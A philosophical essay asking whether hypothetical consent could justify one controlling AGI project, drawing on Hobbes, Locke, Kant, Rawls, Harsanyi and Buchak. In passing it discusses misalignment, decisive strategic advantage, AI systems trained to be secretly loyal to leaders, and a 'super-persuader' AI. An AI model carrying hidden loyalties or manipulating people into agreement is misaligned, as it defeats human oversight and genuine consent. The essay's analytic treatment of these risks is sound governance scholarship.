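# Hypothetical Consent as a Justification for a Single AGI Project

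## The question, and the kinds of consent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A number of companies are competing to build it. Some people who worry about the dangers would prefer a single controlled project that didn't have to race against rivals. Either way, billions of people would live with the result, and nobody has asked them. Defenders of a single project can reply that people would agree to it if they considered it under the right conditions. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, and they have long used it to defend the authority of states. Few authors have applied it directly to an AGI project, so anyone who wants to do so has to draw on arguments about government.

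One of the two dangers that dominate the debate is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers and the public did not intend. Developers cannot yet rule it out because tests can expose failures but cannot prove that none remain, as Akshita Singh explains in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human or human organisation. (US President Donald Trump uses "super intelligence" more loosely for AI in general, a sense that Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* sets aside.) OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said in its 30 November 2026 statement *People must remain in control of the future* that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if people could not understand it.

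Power concentration means that control over decisive resources or force passes to a few people. At the extreme, those people have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note, describes one way this could happen. Once AI systems do AI research themselves, each generation may speed up the development of the next, and the leading project may gain a permanent lead.

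### What a single project could be

In a single AGI project, one body develops AGI while its rivals merge into it or have to stop. That body could be a firm, a government, a coalition of states or a worldwide organisation.

A firm could become the only developer by getting so far ahead that it can prevent anyone else from continuing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described this to his staff in October 2026 as one of three routes for governing superintelligence, and rejected it, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese account of a report in The Information. A second route would merge the main laboratories and hand their most advanced models to an international organisation, which comes close to a worldwide single project. Altman favoured the third, in which separate developers would carry on under a body modelled on the International Atomic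 Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate, and submit to inspection once their models passed a set level of capability.

A government could build AGI itself, as the United States built the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project, or take over the companies already working on it. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues for a takeover in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, and his follow-up column, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, adds that the state should not bail out the owners in the process. State ownership would not by itself create a single project, since a state can own several laboratories and let them compete. A coalition of states could also pool money and staff, as European governments do at CERN, the particle physics laboratory.

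The scope of "single" also needs defining. Forethought asks about a single Western project, which would still face Chinese competitors, and suspects that centralising in the West would lead China to speed up. Its best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

### How developers work now

In late 2026 many organisations are building advanced AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are the leading competitors, and investors keep funding newcomers. Akshita Singh cites a count by The Economist of 29 new research laboratories in two years, with $23 billion between them. The rules are mostly voluntary. On 29 September the heads of the largest companies signed an accord at the White House that recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to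 receive reports or impose sanctions (Görgen 2026, *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*). Trump then set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's dealings with the companies and others (listed in Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force*), but it has no statutory authority (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). By early December there were still "no new laws, no real enforcement", according to an Axios article published by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026).

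Between October and early December 2026 people proposed mergers and takeovers, but no government or leading laboratory is known to have decided on one. Altman told the same staff meeting that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while it waited for everyone to coordinate. In its November statement, the company favoured an industry in which many companies succeed rather than a race with a sole winner. The US attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that development "will continue to be powered by American innovators" (quoted in Novak, *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This*). Advocates of a single project therefore still have time to ask people what they think of it.

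### The argument

The argument from hypothetical consent has three steps:

1. Under conditions C, people would agree to a single project.
2. What people would agree to under conditions C is justified.
3. So a single project is justified.

If both premises hold, the conclusion follows. The wording is a reconstruction, not taken from any particular advocate. Forethought evaluates centralisation by its likely effects on racing, security and power, without appealing to consent. A 2024 paper from Harvard's Ash Center comes closer to the consent argument, since it treats AGI as a choice that a few people at very few companies are making for everyone. But it calls for actual democratic approval, which is a stronger requirement than hypothetical consent.

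Much depends on the conditions, C. They might put people behind a veil of ignorance, where they choose rules without knowing which position they will occupy. They might leave people as they are, with their own interests and their fear of the alternative. Or the test might be only which principles no one could reasonably reject. Choosing C to support one premise tends to weaken the other. The closer C stays to real people, the more the first premise becomes a matter for surveys, which may show that people would not consent. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) cites a September poll, without naming the pollster, in which a majority favoured an immediate halt to superintelligence development. If C makes everyone calm, informed and impartial, it is easier to argue that they would agree, but less obvious why their choices should settle anything for the rest of us. The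 philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a merely hypothetical agreement binds nobody.

C also has to fix the alternatives. Someone might prefer a single project to an unregulated race and still prefer several well-regulated developers to a single project. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable. He proposes a law that would keep the companies separate, audit them all and limit how fast they may use AI to build better AI. If C offers people only a single project or an unregulated race, they can't choose Amodei's law. A single project could also take different forms. It could be a monopoly that gives unchecked power to a small group close to the government, or it could train and test models while private companies adapt and sell them. Forethought thinks the difference between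 good and bad versions matters much more than the number of projects. If so, knowing that people would agree to "a single project" tells us little about what they would accept.

Some advocates argue that AI development will centralise anyway, so the only choice left is which version. Forethought agrees that this would follow if centralisation were inevitable, but doubts that it is. Rising training costs do push towards fewer developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, there is room for a second developer. Governments will want to be involved in AGI for reasons of national security, but defence contracts can give them that involvement. Forethought is most concerned that a leader's systems could improve themselves until it has a decisive strategic advantage. Proposed remedies include outside oversight and requiring the leader to sell competitors the weights (the trained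 parameters) of models built with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. It is fair to doubt that any government would enforce such a requirement in time, but people could still choose or refuse centralisation.

### Actual, tacit, hypothetical and presumed consent

Actual consent is agreement that a living person has given, in words or by a recognised act. If a woman tells her neighbour that he may take her ladder, he is borrowing it, not stealing it. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Munindar Singh, 2022), a paper about software agents, draws on law and philosophy for the conditions of valid consent. The person must communicate her consent without coercion, while mentally fit and paying attention, and her relevant beliefs must be true and complete. The person asking must not mislead her or have power over her.

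No AGI project has consent of this kind from the public. *Crossed Wires*, a column in South Africa's *Daily Maverick*, asks when the rest of us consented to AI and calls for a referendum. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* favors citizens' assemblies in as many countries as possible, but warns that there may be no time for them and instead proposes a quick worldwide consultation on the AI platforms themselves.

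Tacit consent is agreement that others infer from conduct. A diner who orders soup agrees to pay for it without saying so. John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, extended the idea to government, arguing that people who live in a country tacitly consent to its laws. As Munindar Singh recounts, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin objected in the 1960s that this makes consent meaningless, because people are governed in the same way whether or not they consent. She asked instead whether the government is morally good enough to deserve consent, which shifts the question from what people did to what they would or should agree to.

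Hypothetical consent is agreement that people would give under specified conditions but have not given. Suppose three housemates quarrel about cleaning, and one argues that if they had drawn up the rota before they knew who would have the long commute, they would all have agreed to equal turns. That may be true, but they made no such agreement.

Presumed consent means acting on the likely wishes of a particular person who cannot be asked in time. Suppose water is pouring under the door of a flat whose owner is on a plane, and a neighbour forces the lock to turn off the water. (Surgeons reason the same way about an unconscious patient.) The neighbour is relying on a guess about this owner, so if he knows she would rather lose her floor than have anyone inside, he has no excuse, and once she lands he should ring her. The housemate's argument is harder to defeat with facts about individuals.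 If someone protests that he would never have agreed to equal turns, she can answer that he says so only because he now knows about his commute.

### Does using AI count as agreeing to AGI?

One argument relies on actual rather than hypothetical consent. On this view, the public has already consented because people who freely choose AI products accept what the makers are doing, which includes trying to build AGI. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT in February 2026 and passed a billion monthly users in June, according to Noema.

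The argument has some force, because using a product is actual conduct and not just a hypothetical agreement. A subscriber who knows that OpenAI is aiming at superintelligence, thinks the risk is worth running and pays every month would have a weak complaint if she later objected that nobody had asked her.

Most users are not in her position. Munindar Singh notes that people click through whatever terms a company offers because the terms are complicated and they cannot change them. Most people's knowledge of the costs and dangers of AI is also far from "true and complete". Refusing can be difficult too. Data & Society's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* points out that a person who gives up smartphones to protect her privacy risks losing touch with her community. A worker whose colleagues all use AI faces a similar problem.

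Even if every user were well informed and free to leave, using a product would not amount to agreeing to its maker's larger aim. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) observes that companies such as OpenAI and Meta want to go beyond chatbots and build superintelligence. A diner who orders soup does not endorse the restaurant's plan to buy the whole street, even if she has read about the plan in the newspaper. AGI would also affect people who do not use AI as much as it would affect subscribers, so Pitkin's objection to Locke applies again, that an act cannot mark consent if those who decline it get the same treatment.

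The argument from use is even weaker for a *single* project. A user who picks one chatbot over another takes part in a market with several sellers. If she endorses any arrangement by choosing, she endorses that market, and a single project would take the choice away.

### What the project may claim

Even if people would agree to a single project, they might be agreeing to different things. The weakest claim a project can make is that building AGI is permissible. Many people think this needs no one's consent, since nobody polled the public about the printing press or electric light. But those inventions did not threaten to kill everyone, and states did negotiate treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, which might kill on a vast scale. The Ash Center's paper denies that building AGI is even permissible when a few companies decide alone.

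A project may also claim the right to stop its rivals. Permission to build AGI does not include that right, just as permission to open a bakery does not include permission to close the one across the road. Even voluntary cooperation on safety between separate companies may need limited exemptions from antitrust law, as NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* says of Amodei's earlier plan. Closing competitors down requires much more than that. A firm that gets ahead of its rivals may have the power to stop them without any right to do so.

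The claim that others must obey the project goes further again. It concerns legitimacy, the right to rule or impose decisions, which is different from whether the decisions are good. A rival laboratory might switch off its machines because there are soldiers at the door, yet have no duty to obey the project. The claim is especially hard to defend across borders. American voters can at least remove a government that runs such a project, but Brazilians cannot, and Görgen already describes the governments of the Global South as watching from the sidelines.

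Last, a project may claim that it does not wrong the people it exposes to risk. Actual consent supports this claim well. A patient who accepted the known risks of an operation has little ground to say that the surgeon wronged her if one of them occurs. Without consent, an act can be right and still leave somebody with a complaint. In Joel Feinberg's example, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin to survive. He does nothing wrong by going in, but he still owes the owner for the damage. A single AGI project might likewise be entitled to proceed but owe compensation to everyone it put at risk, although the worst accidents would leave nobody to compensate. So a person under conditions C could accept that one project should build AGI, and even that it may close its rivals' laboratories, and still have a complaint if the project harms her.

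## Hobbes's contract and the danger from competing AI projects

The simplest reason to agree to a single project is fear of the alternative. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes based his theory of government on fear. In *Leviathan* (1651), which he wrote during England's civil wars, he argued that people without a government would be in such danger that they would hand all their power to one ruler.

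### What Hobbes argued

Hobbes starts with people who have no government. None of them is safe, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or by joining with others. They fight over possessions and reputation, and also out of distrust, which Hobbes calls diffidence. A farmer who expects his neighbours to attack does best to attack first and to keep subduing people until nobody can hurt him. Even if he only wants a quiet life, he won't last long by only defending himself, because some people enjoy conquest. Hobbes calls this condition war even on days when nobody is fighting, because the threat of fighting persists. Hardly anyone plants or builds, because somebody else may take what they produce.

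People who fear death want to escape the state of war, so each has reason to give up the freedom to do whatever he likes to others. In chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, Hobbes adds the condition that the others must give it up too, since a man who disarms alone leaves himself open to attack. Promises are not enough, because whoever keeps his side of a bargain first has no guarantee that the other will follow, and without a government any reasonable suspicion voids the agreement. The suspicion must rest on something new, since a man who knew of the danger when he promised cannot use it as an excuse later. An alliance for one war doesn't solve the problem either, because the allies fall out once they have beaten the enemy.

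People in Hobbes's state of nature need a power strong enough to punish anyone who cheats. Hobbes proposes a covenant in which each person agrees with every other to authorise one man or assembly and give up the right to govern himself, provided the other does the same. That man or assembly becomes the sovereign, and every subject counts as the author of what the sovereign does.

In chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, Hobbes argues that the sovereign promises nothing. Before the covenant, the crowd is not a single body that anyone could bargain with. If the sovereign made a separate bargain with each person, the bargains would be void once he took office, because each subject would have authorized the act he complained of. If somebody accused the sovereign of breaking his word, no judge could settle the matter, so everyone would return to fighting. Subjects therefore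 cannot depose him for breach of contract. The majority's choice also binds those who voted against it, and even people whom nobody asked must submit or stay at war with the rest.

Hobbes thinks that agreements made from fear are still binding. Someone who promises a ransom to save his life owes the money unless a law releases him. In chapter 20, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, he applies this to conquest. People choose a ruler because they fear one another, and conquered people submit because they fear the conqueror. Hobbes considers both submissions valid because, if fear cancelled agreements, no government could claim anyone's obedience.

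It is unclear what kind of consent Hobbes has in mind. He doubts that the whole world was ever in a state of war, and he describes the covenant "as if" every man spoke the words to every other. Many later readers have taken him to mean hypothetical consent. But he also writes that all of a person's obligations arise from that person's own acts. By that standard, an imagined covenant can show people that they have good reason to accept a ruler, but it cannot oblige them to obey him.

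### Rival developers as Hobbes's neighbours

Applying Hobbes's contract to AI takes some reconstruction, but the first step is already in the AI literature. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) warn that developers racing to reach superintelligence first may spend less on safety research, refuse to delay for testing, and avoid control methods that make their systems slower or weaker.

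An invented example shows why good intentions might not be enough. Suppose two laboratories are equally fast, and a hasty one always beats a careful one. A careful launch has a 2% chance of killing everyone and a hasty launch has a 20% chance. Each laboratory values its own success at 100, its rival's at 50 and catastrophe at 0. These are the results a laboratory can expect on average:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
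|---|---|---|
| This laboratory is careful | 73.5 | 40 |
| This laboratory is hasty | 80 | 60 |

Each laboratory does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does, so both hurry and get 60, although they would get 73.5 if both were careful. If only one is careful, the world is no safer, because the hasty rival launches first and the risk stays at 20%. Each laboratory would therefore welcome a controller who forced both to be careful.

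The result depends on how much each laboratory would dislike the other winning. If a rival's success is worth 90 instead of 50, two careful laboratories can expect about 93 each, and one that cheats a careful rival gets only 80, so neither wants to cheat. Each only needs to know that the other is being careful, which inspectors could confirm. The case for a single controller is therefore strongest when the developers distrust each other's aims, which is also when they will find it hardest to agree on who the controller should be.

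Hobbes observed that the weakest can kill the strongest. Similarly, if the least careful developer launches a misaligned superintelligence, the most careful and most advanced developer dies along with everyone else. Even the leader therefore has some reason to accept a controller, though less if it expects to win safely. Altman's statement that OpenAI could not give up its position while waiting for others to coordinate resembles Hobbes's view that no one has to give up their right to defend themselves unless others do too.

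Bostrom and colleagues propose something close to Hobbes's remedy, which they call conditional stabilization. If only drastic measures would prevent a catastrophic failure of global coordination, then someone should take those measures in time. That may require that some actor be able to set up a singleton (a world order with one decision-making agency at the top), run intensive global surveillance, or suppress dangerous knowledge. They call for a workable option in an emergency, not a single project today, and in the same paper they count any unnecessary concentration of wealth and power as a drawback. They also assume that superintelligence will arrive and do not argue that it is likely.

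Nick Bostrom gives a more general reason for such powers in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some metal, glass and an electric current. According to the hypothesis, at some level of technology devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states can neither reliably stop individuals from doing great harm nor reliably cooperate with each other. Bostrom does not claim to know that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. The remedies he considers are very strong policing and global governance, and he admits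 that a tyrant could use them.

One could extend the urn to AGI projects by counting each project as a draw. If each of five projects has an independent 5% chance of producing a catastrophic system, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. But the projects use similar methods and would probably fail in similar ways, so the draws are not independent. A single project would also train many models, each of them another draw. Merging laboratories cuts the risk only if the merged project builds fewer dangerous systems or tests them better.

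A more basic weakness in the comparison with Hobbes is that his sovereign governs the farmers but does not take over all the farming. *Liberty of Subjects*, a set of Pomona College lecture notes, explains that Hobbes's subjects give up the liberty to govern themselves and get in return rights that limit what other people may do to them. The equivalent for AI would be a regulator that lets several developers work and can shut down any that break the safety rules. Fear of a race is a good reason to want a common power over AI companies, but it takes a further argument to show that this power should also be the only company.

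American laboratories are already under a common power, the United States government, which could enforce safety rules if it chose to, but there is no common power over the United States and China. Hobbes compares kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other, but he does not conclude that kings need a sovereign too. He thinks their standoff doesn't bring the misery that individuals suffer without a government, because kings protect the industry of their own subjects. An advocate of one worldwide project can answer that a misaligned superintelligence would kill the subjects of every king, so states are no longer safe behind their borders. This is a good answer if the risk of misalignment is high.

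Most people who would live with the result are not among the frightened rivals. Bostrom and colleagues mention a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would still bear her share of the risk from superintelligence. In Hobbes's story, everyone is both a threat and a victim, and each person gives up something that the others fear. The girl threatens nobody and has nothing to trade. If the developers tell the world that it must choose between one controlled project and a deadly race that they themselves created, her acceptance looks more like surrender to a conqueror than a pact among neighbours. Hobbes would still consider it binding, but his view is too permissive, since it would let a company that seized power by force claim consent from everyone it frightened into submission.

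### Would one Western project reduce the danger?

Even frightened people would have no reason to agree to Hobbes's contract if a single controller did not make them safer. Forethought examined whether a single Western AGI project would do so. Its note, which Forethought describes as rough, is a careful list of effects with guesses about their size, and it contains no experiment or formal model.

The project would have no Western competitors, which should reduce the pressure to cut corners. Forethought doubts the improvement would be large. Teams inside one project can race each other, and governments could slow separate companies down through regulation. Competition also helps safety in some ways. Companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible, and they may build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

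A merger could lengthen or shorten the lead over China. Pooling Western computing power might speed up the project and lengthen its lead, which would give it time to pause at the critical stage between human-level AI and superintelligence. But a merged project might be slower, because it would be more bureaucratic and less innovative. China might respond by merging its own laboratories, or by trying to delay the Americans, for example with a blockade of Taiwan. And if the government justifies the merger by the need to beat China, it may find it politically very hard to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

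Hobbes foresaw a difficulty of this kind. He writes that joining together gives a small group no security, because among small groups a slight addition to one side can decide the war, and that encourages an attack. A Western project would be a small group in this sense, and its members would still face China.

Theft is another danger, because someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, and thieves might attack before its defences were ready. If it grew larger than the separate companies combined, it would also have more staff and buildings to protect. Forethought concludes that a merger would probably do more to keep weights from minor groups than from China, which has the skill to steal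 them and would have an even stronger motive to do so. It also thinks the government could require strong security from several companies.

Forethought thinks the largest downside of a single project is that it would concentrate power. The project would have no Western rival with the knowledge and the incentive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best systems cheaply or soon, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, because a president can work more closely with one project than with several. All this would make a coup easier. Leaders might train AI systems to be secretly loyal to them, and few outside experts would be able to detect these loyalties. A government could write checks and balances into the project's design, but Forethought points out that leaders can reverse such policies, whereas competing companies have to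 keep selling good products to survive.

This drawback is the main reason Forethought's tentative best guess is against centralising. That judgement rests partly on its estimate that misalignment has less than a 10% chance of leading to doom, and a reader who thinks the chance is much higher could accept the rest of the analysis and still prefer one project. Forethought also names findings that would change its mind, such as evidence that regulation is very unlikely to restrain separate companies. It wrote the note in December 2024 and updated it in March 2025. The United States still has no new law restraining these companies, so on that point the case for a single project is somewhat stronger now. But a government that cannot pass a safety law might not run a single project well either, and Forethought expects good regulation and good central control to depend on the same officials.

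### Polecats, lions and a soulless despotism

John Locke answered the general form of Hobbes's argument in section 93 of the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He considers people who leave the state of nature, where there is no government, by agreeing that laws should restrain everyone except one man. That man keeps all his earlier freedom, and now has far more power and no fear of punishment. To accept this, Locke writes, people would have to be so foolish that they guard against polecats and foxes but are "content, nay, think it safety, to be devoured by lions."

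Locke disputes the premise that people would agree to Hobbes's contract. Someone who fears several reckless companies has reason to fear a single project more if it has their combined power and nobody can stop it. Locke thought people would agree to a government that was itself bound by law. So his objection applies to a project as powerful and as free of obligations as Hobbes's sovereign, but it leaves open whether people would accept one with enforceable limits.

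Hobbes tried to answer this kind of complaint in advance. At the end of *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, he argues that the worst any government does to its people is hardly noticeable next to the horrors of civil war. He adds that rulers gain nothing by weakening their subjects, because their own strength depends on their subjects' vigour. Defenders of a single project can similarly argue that no tyranny is as bad as extinction. Whether this comparison favours a single project depends on how much the project reduces the chance of extinction and how much it raises the chance of tyranny. By Forethought's estimates, the reduction in the chance of extinction is small.

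Immanuel Kant raised a similar worry about world government in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He agreed with Hobbes that states without a common law live in a condition of war, but he preferred a voluntary federation of free states to a single power that absorbs the others. He thought that laws lose their force as a government grows, and that a "soulless despotism" would crush the seeds of goodness and then collapse into anarchy. John Rawls followed him in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), where he expected a world government to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by regions and peoples fighting for their freedom.

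Kant and Rawls were writing about states, and a project that builds AI is not a world government. But it could become something close to one if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. The collapse they warned of would at least end the empire. Kant thought it would collapse because a distant government cannot make its laws effective everywhere. AI could remove that limit. Machines that read every report and watch every street without rest might sustain a worldwide despotism long after human officials would have lost control of it.

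### A sovereign who needs no one

Hobbes's subjects have no contract with their ruler, but they are not helpless. The sovereign's army is made up of his subjects and his money comes from their work, so a ruler who starves them weakens himself. They also keep the right to defend themselves against force. In *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, Hobbes says that a promise to give up this right is always void, and he observes that governments send armed men to take criminals to the gallows because everyone knows they may resist. In chapter 21, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, he says that subjects owe obedience only while the sovereign can protect them.

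A project with superintelligence might not depend on its subjects. Bostrom and colleagues imagine machines that could do almost all human work, including research, and note that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without the support of the public or even of wider elites. Its members could then take more of the country's output and control citizens more closely. The regime would not need to keep its people vigorous, and it could carry on if they refused to work or fight. They would still have the right to defend themselves, but that right is worth little to people whom nobody needs and who have no chance of winning. Hobbes's starting assumption, that the weakest can kill the strongest, would also no longer hold.

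Such a project might not even have to impose itself on people. The same paper describes a "super-persuader", an AI system that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. The paper argues that if one existed, consent would no longer be enough to make a transaction acceptable, and people might need their own AI advisers before their agreement counted. Hobbes accepted fear as a valid motive because the frightened person still chooses for his own good. It is harder to say this of someone whom a machine has persuaded to want whatever the project wants.

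A defender can reply that competition carries the same danger. If one company wins the race and gains a decisive strategic advantage, it will not need anyone's cooperation either, and it will not have asked for anyone's agreement. The defender is right, so the objection applies to any single holder of superintelligence, however it got there. Several projects of similar strength could still restrain one another, as kings do in Hobbes's picture, but only while none of them pulls far ahead.

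The defender can also point out that any project would at first need engineers, chips, electricity and government permission, and that the people who provide these could set conditions before agreeing to help. But the people who agree to an AI project would lose this protection at some point afterward, and might not notice when, whereas Hobbes's ruler depends on his subjects for as long as he rules.

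## Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Hobbes's farmers know who they are when they make their covenant, and rival AI developers would too. A laboratory that expects to win the race can hold out for better terms than one that expects to lose, and people outside the industry have nothing to bargain with. To keep bargaining power out of the agreement, some philosophers imagine people choosing behind a veil of ignorance. Behind it, a person choosing how the world should build AGI would not know whether she runs a leading laboratory, drives a bus in Lagos or has never used a computer.

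The veil removes one cause of the race. The two laboratories in the earlier example both hurried because each valued its own success above its rival's. Someone who does not know which laboratory is hers has no reason to care which one succeeds, so she wants both to be careful. But she still has to weigh the possible outcomes for herself, and the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls, who made the veil famous, disagreed about how she should do so.

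### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi proposed the idea in papers of 1953 and 1955, and defended it against Rawls in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975). He distinguishes personal preferences from moral ones. A rich man who prefers capitalism because socialism would make him a minor official has a personal preference. To form a moral preference, he must choose between the two systems as if he had an equal chance of taking anyone's place in either, which is a 1/n chance for each place in a society of n people.

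Harsanyi adds that a rational person maximises expected utility. Utility is a number for how much an outcome matters to someone. To find the expected utility of an option, the chooser multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. When every probability is 1/n, the sum is

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

which is the average utility of everyone in the society. A rational person behind Harsanyi's veil therefore chooses the society in which people are best off on average, and Harsanyi concludes that morality is utilitarian.

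The chooser has to imagine having other people's tastes as well as their circumstances. Harsanyi says a college deciding whether to serve its students a lot of fish should ask whether the students like fish. He thinks such comparisons between people are possible in principle because the same psychological laws govern everyone, so anyone with your body and your past would have your tastes. He admits that people often get these comparisons wrong in practice.

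Harsanyi says we can read the equal chances as a moral rule that everyone's interests should start with the same weight. They are not a forecast, since nobody believes that a lottery really assigned people to their lives. In the AGI case, the equal chances therefore cover only who the chooser will turn out to be, and she cannot use them to estimate how likely a misaligned system is to kill everyone.

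A forum post, *Rawls' veil of ignorance supports maximizing expected value*, applies the same reasoning to gambles with lives. In its example, 500 people are in danger and there are two ways to help them. One gives each person an 80% chance of surviving, and the other gives each a 90% chance. Any of the 500 would choose the 90%. The post argues that this answers the objection that it is wrong to take risks with other people's lives, because behind the veil every option is a risk to the person choosing. A defender of a single AGI project can use this argument, since refusing to centralise also exposes people to danger.

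The same reasoning has an awkward consequence when the danger is extinction. A disaster that is certain to kill a tenth of humanity gives each person a 10% chance of dying, and so does a 10% chance that everyone dies. A chooser who cares only about her own prospects should be indifferent between them. Most people would think the second much worse because it might end humanity, but she has no reason to agree unless the veil also covers people who are not yet born.

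### Rawls and the worst outcome

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) calls the situation behind the veil the original position. The people in it know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, talents or aims in life. They choose the basic principles of their society and leave particular laws and policies for later, so asking them to choose between two AI policies extends the device beyond Rawls's use of it. Rawls also rejects Harsanyi's assumption that they have an equal chance of being anyone. They have only "the vaguest knowledge of likelihoods", and he thinks they would be wary of relying on a guess that they might have to justify to their descendants.

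He suggests that they would reason by something like maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He illustrates the rule with a table of gains and losses, in hundreds of dollars:

| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| Decision 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| Decision 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

The worst result is a loss of $700 for the first decision, a loss of $800 for the second, and a gain of $500 for the third, so someone who follows maximin chooses the third.

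Rawls thinks maximin is reasonable under certain conditions, though not in general. The chooser must have good reason to distrust estimates of probability, care very little about gains above the minimum she can guarantee herself, and face the risk of otherwise ending up with something she could hardly accept. Mandle (2015), in *Maximin rule of choice*, stresses that Rawls argues that people in the original position meet these conditions, rather than simply stipulating that they would use the rule. They cannot estimate where they will end up, they care more about protecting their basic interests than about getting extra, and some of the principles on offer would leave those interests unprotected, such as one that allowed slavery whenever it made society happier overall.

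Rawls concludes that people behind the veil would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, as extensive as possible. The second allows inequalities in wealth and power only if the positions that carry them are open to all and the worst-off group benefits. He calls the requirement to benefit the worst-off group the difference principle. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) wrote that this principle and the maximin rule for choosing under uncertainty are "two very different things", and he set out to defend the principle without relying on the rule. A reader can therefore reject the maximin rule and still think that the worst-off should come first.

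Only part of Rawls's argument for maximin applies to AGI. Estimates of the danger are unreliable, as his argument requires, because there are no past superintelligences to learn from. But Rawls also favors maximin because it secures a tolerable minimum, and neither competing projects nor a single project can secure one, since either might kill everyone. A ban on AGI would not satisfy a maximin chooser either, because a nuclear war or an engineered plague could still kill everyone, and under maximin the probability doesn't matter.

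### Harsanyi's objections to maximin

Suppose, Harsanyi writes, that you live in New York and have two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in the city. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but you would have to fly there, and the plane might crash. The worst outcome is a poor job if you stay and death if you go. If you follow maximin, you must stay in New York, however safe the plane is and however much you want to go, and you can never cross a street or drive over a bridge either.

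Rawls had already accepted that maximin is a poor guide to ordinary choices, so this example does not refute him. Harsanyi's more damaging claim is that maximin gives sensible answers only where expected utility would give nearly the same ones. For example, if the three circumstances in Rawls's own table are equally likely, the average gain is about $433 for each of the first two decisions and about $633 for the third, so someone comparing averages would also choose the third.

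Rawls considered a case where the two methods give different answers. One option yields either 0 or n, and the other yields either 1/n or 1. A maximin chooser always takes the second, even if n is a million and she is giving up an even chance of a million for a guaranteed millionth. Rawls agrees that this becomes irrational at some point, but replies that such extreme trade-offs do not come up when people choose principles for a whole society, because equal liberty and open access to jobs keep the gaps between people from growing so large. This reply may work for tax policy, but AGI could bring trade-offs that are just as extreme. If a single project cut the chance of extinction from 20% to one in a million, a maximin chooser would see no improvement, because extinction would still be possible.

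Harsanyi also argues that people's choices imply probabilities even if they decline to state them. Suppose you can choose between a free bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if she loses. If you pick the first, you are acting as if she has at least an even chance. By the same reasoning, Harsanyi says, a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly so, and he sees no justification for that. Similarly, a minister who refuses to estimate the danger from competing laboratories and lets them carry on is acting as if the danger were small or a merger would do little to reduce it.

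Harsanyi's last objection is to the difference principle itself. In his example, two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second is dying of cancer and would gain a few months. As Harsanyi reads the difference principle, the second patient should get the drug because she is worse off. Most people would give it to the first, who would gain decades. One can agree with Harsanyi here and still feel that the worst-off deserve more weight than he gives them.

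### Buchak's middle way

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a rule that gives the worst-off extra weight but not all the weight. Her *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017) compares two policies. Under the first, everyone has a life of utility 4. Under the second, 20% of people have a life of utility 1, 50% have 4, 29% have 6 and 1% have 7. The second has an average utility of 4.01, so Harsanyi's chooser narrowly prefers it. A maximin chooser prefers the first, because its worst life has a utility of 4 rather than 1.

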